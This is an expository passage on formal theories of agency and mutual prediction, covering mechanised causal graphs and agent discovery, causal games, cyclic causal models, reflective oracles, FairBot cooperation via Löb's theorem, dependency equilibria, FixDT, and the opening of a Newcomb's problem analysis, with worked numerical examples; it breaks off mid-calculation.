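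Each mechanism has an arrow to its own event variable, and arrows can also join one mechanism to another. An arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of Y means that changing how X works changes how Y works, even when everything else stays fixed.

Researchers often assume that no such arrows exist. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of altitude and temperature. Countries differ in altitude, but the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. Decision rules break this assumption because, for example, a firm sets its prices differently if its customers start to care more about price.

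### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The firm is an agent by this definition, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

The formal definition of an agent starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, which normally means that they expect an action to have some desirable result. The definition itself requires only that the system's policy respond to a change if the system has had a chance to learn about it, and has no variable for what the system expects.

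Kenton and colleagues point out that the definition resembles Garrabrant's description of an agent as a mechanism through which the future affects the past. The arrow runs from the mechanism of a later outcome to the rule behind an earlier decision. But the arrow starts from how the outcome comes about, not from the outcome that actually occurs, so nothing has to travel backwards in time.

### The mouse and the cheese

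Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure for finding agents by experiment, and illustrate it with a mouse. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability p = 75% and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 90% and on the left otherwise. The graph of events is:

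Choice → position → whether the mouse gets the cheese

The three mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the ice (p) and the placing of the cheese (q). If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 70%. If it goes left, the probability is 30%. In general, the probability is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) higher if it goes right than if it goes left.

**Finding the arrows.** The experimenter takes each ordered pair of variables, holds all the others fixed by intervention, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. Forcing the mouse to choose left instead of right changes its position, so an arrow runs from choice to position. To test whether the decision rule responds to the ice or the cheese, the experimenter must change one of them over many trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change. Moving the cheese in a single trial after the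 mouse has finished learning would intervene on an event, and the mouse could not adapt to it.

The table shows what the mouse would learn under different conditions. It assumes that the mouse goes right whenever both sides are equally good.

| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
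| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Right |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Right |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | Right |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | Right |

Starting from the first row, changing the ice changes the rule, and so does changing the cheese. An arrow therefore runs from each of these mechanisms to the decision rule. Training the mouse to follow a different rule affects neither the ice nor the placing of the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.

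**Finding what the mouse wants.** The mouse responds to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. To separate means from ends, Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it passes two tests:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects any other event.
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when V no longer affects any other event.

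The arrow from the ice fails the first test. If a fair coin decides where the cheese goes (q = 50%), the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese, and it goes right whatever the ice is like. The arrow from the cheese passes both tests. It passes the first because getting the cheese affects no other event in the graph, so there is nothing to cut. It passes the second because the mouse stops responding to changes in where the cheese is if the ice is so slippery that the mouse's choice doesn't affect its position (p = 50%).

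**Labelling the variables.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. The choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither. The procedure identifies the choice as a decision without needing that label in advance. In larger graphs, decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

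In the umbrella example, the modeller could add a variable for whether the person stays dry. The procedure would then classify the person as an agent and the machine as a process, because only the person's rule responds to changes in its consequences.

### What the procedure is guaranteed to find

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

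- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, after any change to the mechanisms.
- They always break ties in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- Experimenters can make any variable respond to its causes in any way they like.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from every other agent's.

The theorem shows that experiments can identify decisions and utilities in systems that already contain them. It doesn't show that whatever passes the tests is an agent, and without the assumptions the procedure can produce false positives. The abstract of the 2022 paper describes an algorithm for discovering agents from data. A later version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, refers to discovering "the presence of agents" and adds the conditions that the set of variables is given and that certain assumptions hold.

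Mechanisms can be informative even if nobody runs the experiments. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing users towards extreme views. The system would be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. In an ordinary influence diagram, the system appears to have no reason to change anyone's opinions. But if the designers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. The influence diagram is the same whether or not the designers fitted the model to past clicks, but the mechanised graph has an arrow from the users' reactions to the predicted clicks only if they did.

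### Two players who adapt to each other

With two players, either player's decision rule can depend on the other's. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch gave a d-separation test for this in 2003. Another variable's mechanism matters to a decision if knowing it could still help the player predict their payoff, given what they see and do. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their procedure draws an arrow from a mechanism into a decision rule exactly when the mechanism meets this condition.

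In the chess example, White makes one move and Black replies to it. White's best move depends on how Black would reply to each move, so an arrow runs from Black's rule to White's rule. Black sees the move and doesn't need to know the rule that produced it, so no arrow runs back:

Black's rule → White's rule → White's move → Black's reply

The original loop disappears because White adapts to Black's rule for replying rather than to the reply itself, like a chess player who works out how the opponent would reply to each candidate move.

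The loop doesn't disappear if each player has to guess something that the other's rule determines. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives an example based on Michael Spence's model of the job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they are lazy, and decides whether to offer them a job. The payoffs are:

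- The worker gets 5 for a job offer. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2.
- The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

In the graph of events, the worker's temperament affects their education, which affects the offer, so there is no loop. But the worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires, and the firm's best rule depends on what a degree reveals about the worker, which depends on the worker's rule. Each decision rule therefore has an arrow to the other.

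Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working. If the firm hires only graduates, both types of worker go to university, since a job is worth more to them than the degree costs. The firm then can't use degrees to tell the types apart, but it still gains by hiring graduates, because hiring a random worker gives it 0.5 on average and rejecting one gives it −0.5. The workers' rule and the firm's rule are therefore consistent with each other. Another consistent pair has the firm hiring everyone and nobody going to university. Workers don't need a degree to get the job, and the firm still does best by hiring people without degrees.

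Fox calls the framework for such cases causal games. A causal game is an influence diagram with any number of players, in which every arrow is causal. In the mechanised version, each decision has a rationality relation, which lists the acceptable decision rules for each setting of the mechanisms that affect it. When the acceptable rules are the best responses to the other players' rules, a set of rules that satisfies every relation is a Nash equilibrium. The cycle of arrows represents the requirement that the rules be consistent with each other.

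The distinction between mechanisms and events matters for predicting the effects of an intervention. Suppose the firm hires only graduates and the university closes. The firm hires everyone if it knows about the closure in time to change its rule, but nobody if it has already fixed its rule.

A cycle can also have no solution, as in rock-paper-scissors when the players can't randomise. Fox shows that when players can forget what they knew or did earlier, an equilibrium may not exist even if they randomise separately at each decision. The graph represents the loop in all these cases, but it doesn't show which solution will occur, and finding one requires game-theoretic or other fixed-point methods.

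Kenton and colleagues' formal definitions assume that the equations always have exactly one solution, which isn't true of the job market. Their search for arrows doesn't depend on this assumption. To test whether the firm's rule responds to the worker's, an experimenter fixes the worker's rule, which breaks the loop and leaves the firm with an ordinary decision problem. The assumption matters only for predicting what the players will do when both are free to adapt.

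### How the arrows arise over time

Arrows between mechanisms can summarise a learning process. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a gambler who chooses between slot machines. On the first day, the gambler picks a machine and it pays out some amount. The gambler's policy on the second day depends on that choice and payment. If a modeller leaves the first day's choice and payment out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the machines' payout odds to the second day's policy. If the modeller then merges the two days' odds into one variable and the two days' policies into another, the result is a graph like the mouse's.

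Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, develops this idea for systems that run for many steps. He adds arrows from events to the mechanisms of later steps, so that experience can change a decision rule. In his main example, each step has a situation A, an action B and a reward C, which can each be 0 or 1. The learner's rule consists of two probabilities:

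- q₀ is the chance that the learner chooses B = 1 when A = 0.
- q₁ is the chance that it chooses B = 1 when A = 1.

Both start at 50%. After each step, the probability for the current situation changes by

0.05 × (2C − 1) × (2B − 1)

A reward therefore makes the learner 5 percentage points more likely to repeat the action in that situation, and the lack of a reward makes it 5 points less likely. Once a probability reaches 0 or 1, it stays there.

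Another number, r, determines which actions tend to earn rewards. The learner does better by copying A if r is below 0.25, and by choosing the opposite of A if r is above 0.25. It usually ends up with the better rule. The description of the system doesn't include a goal, but changing r changes the rule the learner ends up with. Kenton and colleagues look for arrows that represent this kind of dependence.

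Ånestrand then builds a "temporally abstracted model", which leaves out the learning and describes only how the system can behave once it has settled. He requires that the learned rule no longer change and that the probabilities of events stay the same from one step to the next. These requirements replace the rationality relations in a causal game. They come from the system's dynamics, so he doesn't have to assume that anyone chooses well. In the worked example, however, he assumes for simplicity that the learner finds the best rule.

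The learner's actions can also affect which situations it meets. Suppose r is above 0.25 and the next situation is always the opposite of the last action. If the learner has settled on B = 1 for A = 0, and A is now 0, the next situation is also A = 0. The learner stays there forever and never learns what to do when A = 1. It can get stuck in the other situation in the same way. The situation determines which rule the learner acquires, and the rule determines which situation persists, so Ånestrand draws arrows in both directions between them.

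The steps of this process happen in order, so the loop appears only when the model leaves out time, as with the thermostat. A model without time can't be used to predict which situation the learner will get stuck in, because that depends on chance events early in the process.

The model alone can't test for agency, since a system can reach a stable state without containing a learning agent. Ånestrand also requires the learned rule to stop changing completely. He argues that someone who constantly changes their mind isn't optimising for anything, and that a modeller should treat them as part of the environment. Yet an agent should start adapting again if its environment changes.

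### What the modeller still decides

Which variables count as decisions depends on what else is in the graph. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
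| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

*Discovering Agents* acknowledges that the labels make sense only relative to a choice of variables. This choice can also change the number of agents. In one type of reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" follows the critic's advice. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents with different aims, while a coarser graph contains one. In the comments on the paper's online summary, one author expected that such changes of detail would not affect whether a graph contains any agents, but had no results to prove this.

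Mechanised graphs also restrict the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers never to include two variables if a value of one rules out a value of the other. Under this rule, a graph can't contain both a list of numbers and its mean, or both White's perfect guess and Black's reply. Mechanised graphs therefore avoid the problem of copies and summaries but don't solve it. If two players run the same program, the modeller has to decide whether changing one player's rule also changes the other's. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this decision to distinguish theories of rational choice.

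The modeller also has to choose how far back to look for adaptation. If somebody modified a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with its design process, because designers who knew about the modification would have built it differently. Similarly, a trained reinforcement learning system whose policy no longer changes isn't usually an agent, but the training process is.

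A commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author replied that reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects an agent-like decision by evolution. This answer is consistent but makes the definition very broad. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the size of the rock would count as a decision for the same reason. The author hoped to develop a narrower notion of "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but described these ideas as half-developed.

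The procedure must also distinguish adapting from merely responding. A thermostat responds to the temperature without changing its rule. Suppose the mouse sees a sign showing which side the cheese is probably on. A modeller could say that the mouse's decision rule changes whenever the sign does, or could include the sign as an event, in which case the mouse always follows the same rule, "go where the sign points". Even Ånestrand's learner follows a fixed rule if its whole history counts as an input.

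The author answered that repeated games, such as the slot machines, provide a natural division, where whatever happens within one round is an event and whatever determines behaviour across rounds is a mechanism. This works for the mouse, but Roman Leventov, another commenter, objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that other players can anticipate this. Ånestrand also acknowledges that it can be unclear whether something is an event or a mechanism. In his models, the modeller marks something as a possible decision rule by calling it a mechanism that experience can change, and so supplies part of what the procedure was supposed to discover.

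Leventov also argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it is visible only through the events it governs. Kenton and colleagues themselves say modellers should know how to measure and change every mechanism. When asked about the cost of the experiments, the author said their main value is conceptual, because they make arguments about agents more precise even if nobody can run the experiments in practice.

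### Agents that the procedure misses

Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of game that break their assumption about separate groups of decisions and utilities. In one, a robot helps a human whose preferences it doesn't know, and they share the same utility. The procedure correctly finds the arrows between their mechanisms, but then labels the robot and human as a single agent.

In the other, a player benefits only by influencing somebody else's rule. Suppose Ann leaves food in either the kitchen or the shed each night, and her cat decides where to sleep before it can see or smell the food. The cat wants to be near the food, and Ann wants only to keep the cat out of the kitchen. On any one night, where she puts the food doesn't affect where the cat sleeps. But if she always puts it in the shed, the cat learns to sleep there.

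The procedure doesn't identify Ann as an agent. When an experimenter holds the cat's rule fixed, Ann's choice makes no difference to what she cares about, so her rule has nothing to respond to. She influences the cat only by being predictable, and the procedure misses this influence because it assumes that each player makes the best response to the others' rules. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence and how to extend the procedure to detect them.

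## Keeping the loop and solving for a fixed point

A factored space shows which acts are consistent when two players predict each other exactly, and a mechanised graph shows which decision rules have to be consistent with each other. Neither includes a method for finding a solution. Other theories keep the loop and look for a fixed point, an assignment of values or probabilities that satisfies all the loop's equations at once. Only some of them require beliefs to do this.

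### Causal equations with cycles

Suppose two cafés set the price of a coffee at the same moment, and each has a perfect forecast of the other's price. Let x and y be the prices in dollars:

x = 0.5y + 1

y = 0.4x + 2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.2x + 2, so x = 2.5 and y = 3. You can also find the solution by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly. Starting with y = 0 gives x = 1, then y = 2.4, then x = 2.2, and each round removes 80% of the remaining error. Two linear equations like these have exactly one solution unless the two slopes multiply to 1.

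*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of such models. A model consists of variables, an equation for each one, and independent noise terms with a probability distribution. A solution is a set of random variables that satisfies all the equations with probability 1. The theory has no terms for beliefs or agents, so in the café example the forecasts appear only as the dependence of each price on the other.

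Loops between yes/no variables may not have exactly one solution, as the chess game showed. Ann and Ben are each deciding whether to go to a party, and each predicts the other perfectly. If each copies the other, they can both go or both stay. They could also both follow the same biased coin and go 30% of the time, so the equations don't determine how likely they are to go. If Ann still copies Ben but Ben would rather avoid her, there is no solution.

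Bongers and colleagues prove that a model has a solution if and only if its equations have one for almost every value of the noise. Suppose Ben tosses a coin, then copies Ann on heads and avoids her on tails. The equations have two solutions for heads and none for tails, so the model as a whole has no solution.

A model is called "simple" if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution for almost every value of the noise and any values of the other variables. Simple models keep most of the advantages of acyclic ones, including unique probabilities after any intervention. The café model is simple, but a loop between two players with fixed yes/no rules never is, because it has either two solutions or none. Noise can make a yes/no cycle simple. In the dance where a coin decides who leads, the graph has arrows both ways, but the equations have one solution for each result of the coin.

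### Interventions in a cycle

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, just as it does without a cycle. If a regulator fixes the first café's price at $4, the second charges 0.4 × 4 + 2 = $3.60. The first café's price no longer responds to the second's, so there is no further effect. Raising the first café's costs, by contrast, leaves the loop intact. If its equation becomes x = 0.5y + 2, the prices become $3.75 and $3.50. The first café's price rises by $1.25, although the constant in its equation rose by only $1.

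Intervening on a prediction can make an unsolvable loop solvable. In the chess game, no guess by the cautious White can be correct. If somebody convinces White that an attack is coming, White holds the pawn back and Black doesn't attack. These values satisfy the remaining equations even though White's guess is wrong, because the intervention removed the equation that required the guess to be correct.

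An intervention can also destroy a solution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example with three unnamed variables, which could be wages, prices and a central bank's policy:

- Wages = Prices + N₁
- Prices = Wages + Policy + N₂
- Policy = −Wages + N₃

The noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent and normally distributed. The model has a solution because the policy counteracts wages. If the bank instead fixes the policy at 1, the first two equations give Wages = Wages + 1 + N₁ + N₂. This requires the two noise terms to add up to exactly −1, which has probability zero. Fixing prices as well breaks the loop, and the model has a solution again.

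### Predictions as probabilities

Suppose a player always does the opposite of what a predictor expects. Any yes/no prediction will be wrong, but a predicted probability can be correct. The player acts if the predicted probability of acting is below 50% and refrains if it is above 50%. A prediction of 70% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and a prediction of 20% makes it 100%. Only a prediction of 50% can be correct, and only if the player then tosses a fair coin to decide. If the player always refrains at 50%, no prediction is correct.

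If the true probability f(p) changes continuously with the prediction p, there is always a fixed point. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the graph of f must meet the line y = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many probabilities at once. The contrary player's response jumps at 1/2, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. Kakutani's theorem covers this case by allowing a range of responses to the same prediction, such as acting with any probability when p is exactly 1/2.

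However, a probability is a weaker prediction. A forecast of 1/2 can be right about how often the player acts, but it doesn't show what the player will do on a particular occasion.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program can't. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

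Suppose a program L asks an oracle whether L will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is more than 1/2, L outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so q would be 0.
- If q is less than 1/2, L outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so q would be 1.
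- If q is exactly 1/2, L outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only q = 1/2 is consistent.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can do this for all programs at once by using two infinite tables. One lists the chance that the oracle answers yes to each question, and the other lists the chance that each program outputs 1. For any pair of tables, they define a set of corrected pairs. A corrected answer must agree with the program's listed probability, and a program's corrected probability must follow from its next step of computation. A pair of tables that is one of its own corrections gives a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem proves that such a pair exists but doesn't show how to find it.

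An agent with two options can make a decision by asking the oracle one question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of options 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

This is greater than 1/2 exactly when option 1 is better, so the agent can simply take the option that the oracle's answer indicates.

In the party example, suppose Ann and Ben each get 3 if both go, 2 if both stay, 1 for staying while the other goes and 0 for going alone. If Ben goes with probability q, Ann expects 3q from going and 2 − q from staying. She should go if q is more than 1/2 and stay if it is less. The same is true for Ben, so there are three consistent possibilities, which are the game's Nash equilibria: both certainly go, both certainly stay, or each goes with probability 1/2.

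Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions on the questions they ask. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. Ann and Ben would go to the party with one oracle and stay home with another, even though their programs are the same.

Game theory usually requires a list of players, but with reflective oracles an agent can treat other players as ordinary parts of its environment. Each agent has a utility function, a probability distribution over possible worlds and a model of what each option would cause, so this approach still assumes beliefs.

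*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct players whose priors have a grain of truth in any computable game. Some of these players come within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know the game they are playing. Their strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can revise its answer until it settles on the right one, though there may be no way to tell when it has.

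### Cooperation by proof

Two programs can also cooperate without using probabilities. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduces FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers.

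Let A be the sentence "program 1 cooperates" and B the sentence "program 2 cooperates". Write □A for "PA contains a proof of A". If both programs are FairBots, PA can verify from their code that

□B → A and □A → B

In this notation, Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □S → S, it also proves S. Let S be "A and B".

1. Suppose PA contains a proof of S.
2. It then also contains a proof of A and a proof of B, since each follows from S.
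3. Program 1 finds the proof of B and cooperates. Program 2 finds the proof of A and cooperates.
4. S is therefore true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The proof supposed in step 1 really exists, so both programs find what they need and cooperate.

Löb's theorem relies on another kind of fixed point, a sentence T that is equivalent to "if T has a proof, then S is true". Gödel's methods let us construct T. Suppose T has a proof. Then PA proves the if-then statement, and it also proves that T has a proof, so it proves S. The theorem assumes that PA proves □S → S, so S is true. Therefore, if T has a proof, then S is true, which is equivalent to T. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves T and hence S.

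This derivation doesn't refer to beliefs or to the programs' payoffs. Whether a proof exists is a fact of arithmetic. But the theory takes the programs and their options as given, so it doesn't explain what makes something an agent.

If we wrote the FairBots' rules as A = B and B = A, mutual defection would also be a solution. Löb's theorem excludes it because the programs respond to proofs rather than directly to each other's actions. Using proofs also gives an answer when the ordinary equations have no solution. Suppose program 1 is a FairBot, and program 2 cooperates only if PA has no proof that program 1 cooperates. Assume that PA proves only true statements about the programs.

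- If program 1 cooperated, PA would have a proof that program 2 cooperates, so program 2 would cooperate. But PA can also verify that program 1 finds this proof and cooperates. Program 2 would then defect, which is a contradiction.
- Program 1 therefore defects. PA has no proof that it cooperates, so program 2 cooperates.

Program 2 cooperates, but PA can't prove it, so program 1 can't respond to that cooperation. The contradiction disappears because program 1 no longer predicts perfectly.

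Under the same assumption about PA, a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses two FairBots as an example of a Nash equilibrium in a game where the players choose programs rather than acts. If mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1, a player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2, because the other player's FairBot defects too.

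A search through all possible proofs might never end, so a practical FairBot needs a limit. Critch proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two copies that search only proofs up to length k still cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small for them to complete any proof, they defect. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific formal system as an open problem. It also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs.

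Levine describes another type of program, which runs its opponent's code instead of looking for a proof. Suppose each program cooperates immediately 5% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations eventually ends when one program cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that act. Both players therefore cooperate. If the programs instead defected immediately 5% of the time, both would always defect.

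### Equilibria with correlated acts

In the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria, each player's act can be evidence about the other's. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of acts in which every act a player might choose has the highest expected payoff, given what that act indicates about the other player.

Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Let s be the chance that the other player cooperates if you cooperate, and t the chance that they cooperate if you defect. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3t + (1 − t) = 1 + 2t. If players sometimes choose each act, the two payoffs must be equal, which requires

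s − t = 1/2

The other player must therefore be 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you do. If both players cooperate equally often, there is one such distribution for every chance of cooperation between 0 and 100%:

| Chance that each player cooperates | Both cooperate | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Both defect | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
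| 20% | 12% | 8% | 8% | 72% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 72% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 1.8 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the two ends of this range. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that the other cooperates given that you defect is undefined, because your defecting has probability zero. Spohn's definition handles this by treating the equilibrium as a limit of distributions that give every act a positive probability.

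Dependency equilibria reintroduce belief, because players compare their options using conditional probabilities. They also do not explain where the correlation comes from, and the condition on s and t allows infinitely many solutions.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) avoids this multiplicity by assuming that players are rational and predict each other correctly in all possible worlds. If one player had chosen differently, the other would have predicted that too. The paper also assumes that players can't randomise and that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Fourny finds the solution by repeatedly removing outcomes that give a player less than they could guarantee themselves.

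In the same prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. This removes the two outcomes where one player cooperates alone and gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, so cooperating now guarantees 2. This removes mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

The method also works for games that treat the players differently. In one of Fourny's examples, the first player chooses a row and the second a column, and each cell lists the first player's payoff before the second's:

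| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is F and C, which gives the players 5 and 6. The first player can guarantee 5 by choosing F, and the second can guarantee 3 by choosing C. Only three outcomes give both players at least this much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, D guarantees the first player 6 and A guarantees the second player 8, so only (6, 8) remains, which gives both players more than the Nash equilibrium does.

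Fourny proves that such an equilibrium is unique when it exists, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But it doesn't always exist. Suppose two people meet at a narrow doorway. Each gets 3 for going first, 2 for going second, 1 if both wait and 0 if both go. Each can guarantee 1 by waiting, which removes the outcome where both go. Going then guarantees 3, so each player rules out every outcome in which they don't go first, and no outcome remains.

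This approach assumes knowledge and rationality rather than deriving them. Fourny notes that the players only need to believe these assumptions, whether or not they are true. A player who mistakenly believes that everyone can predict them will still cooperate.

### Choosing what to believe

*FixDT*, an essay on fixed-point decision theory, makes belief even more central. It credits the idea mainly to Garrabrant. The agent starts with a function f, where f(p) gives the probabilities of events if the agent believes p. The agent must settle on a fixed point, where f(p) = p, so that holding the belief doesn't make it inaccurate. If there are several fixed points, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

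The essay's examples include a news channel whose forecasts can cause bank runs. To put numbers on this, suppose a bank has three large depositors, who each independently withdraw their money with the probability of failure that the channel reports. The bank fails if at least two of them withdraw, so

f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The fixed points are 0%, 50% and 100%. The channel would be right if it reported any of these, and *FixDT* recommends 0% because nobody wants the bank to fail.

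Actions work the same way. If a robot's motor turns on when the robot believes it will, the robot can move by choosing the right belief. The theory therefore doesn't need a separate category for actions, which are just events that respond to the agent's beliefs. The difficulty is learning which events respond this way, because the agent sees whether the bank fails but not what would have happened after a different forecast.

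Suppose the channel gives equal weight to the correct function f and to a pessimistic one that moves any forecast halfway towards 100%. Averaging them gives

p = ½(3p² − 2p³) + ½ × (p + 1)/2

The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 1. The channel reports that the bank will certainly fail, and it does. Both functions predicted the failure, so the channel never learns that a forecast of 0% would also have come true.

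Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If the channel reports 60%, the bank fails 64.8% of the time. Correcting the report to 64.8% raises the rate to 71.6%, and further corrections lead towards 100%. Repeated correction moves nearby forecasts away from the fixed point at 50% and towards the attractive ones at 0% and 100%. The essay suggests that agents may be able to learn only the attractive fixed points, which can be terrible. A commenter saw no problem with this limit and sketched how an agent under it could learn which of two systems it controls.

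*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies a loop between actions and beliefs over time. An agent has a probability distribution over acyclic causal models, chooses the best action according to that distribution and observes some of the results. The agent is in a steady state if its beliefs can account for what it observes after taking the action that is best according to those beliefs.

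Such beliefs can still be false. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun won't rise without it. The sun always rises after the ritual, so they have no reason to change their minds. Skipping the ritual once would show them their mistake, but their beliefs give them a reason not to. Unlike causal equations and FairBots, this theory treats belief as basic.

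### Which fixed point the players reach

These methods lead to different outcomes when Ann and Ben each want to go to the party only if the other goes:

| Method | Possible outcomes | What selects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic equations | Both go, both stay or any mixture of the two | Nothing in the model |
| Reflective oracles | Both go, both stay or each goes half the time | The oracle |
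| Proof search | Both go or both stay | The act that requires a proof |
| Dependency equilibria | Infinitely many distributions | Nothing in the definition |
| Perfect prediction | Both go | Removing outcomes worse than a guaranteed payoff |
| FixDT | Both go, if each believes that the other's choice is tied to theirs | Expected utility |

With proof search, the outcome depends on how the programmer writes the rule. If each program goes when it can prove that the other will go, and otherwise stays, then by Löb's theorem both go. If each stays when it can prove that the other will stay, and otherwise goes, then both stay by the same argument. Under either rule the programs seem to copy each other, but the rules differ in what a program does when it finds no proof.

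Repeated adjustment can also select a fixed point, but which one depends on where the process starts. A news channel that starts with a forecast of 60% and keeps correcting it will end up at 100%, while one that starts at 40% will end up at 0%. The equation f(p) = p doesn't include the starting point, so a modeller who wants to predict the outcome has to put time back into the model.

Players who select fixed points separately also have to select the same one. Reflective oracles ensure this by giving every agent access to the same oracle, but FixDT doesn't guarantee it. At the narrow doorway, each person could choose the fixed point where he or she goes first and the other waits. Both would then step forward, and both predictions would be wrong.

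## What the frameworks say about Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the player either takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000 or takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is better because they disagree about which facts the player should treat as changing with the choice.

### Three ways to calculate

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes.

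Evidential decision theorists condition on the act, so they take only the opaque box. If the player takes only that box, it is 99% likely to be full, and the average payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the player takes both boxes, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full, and the average payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

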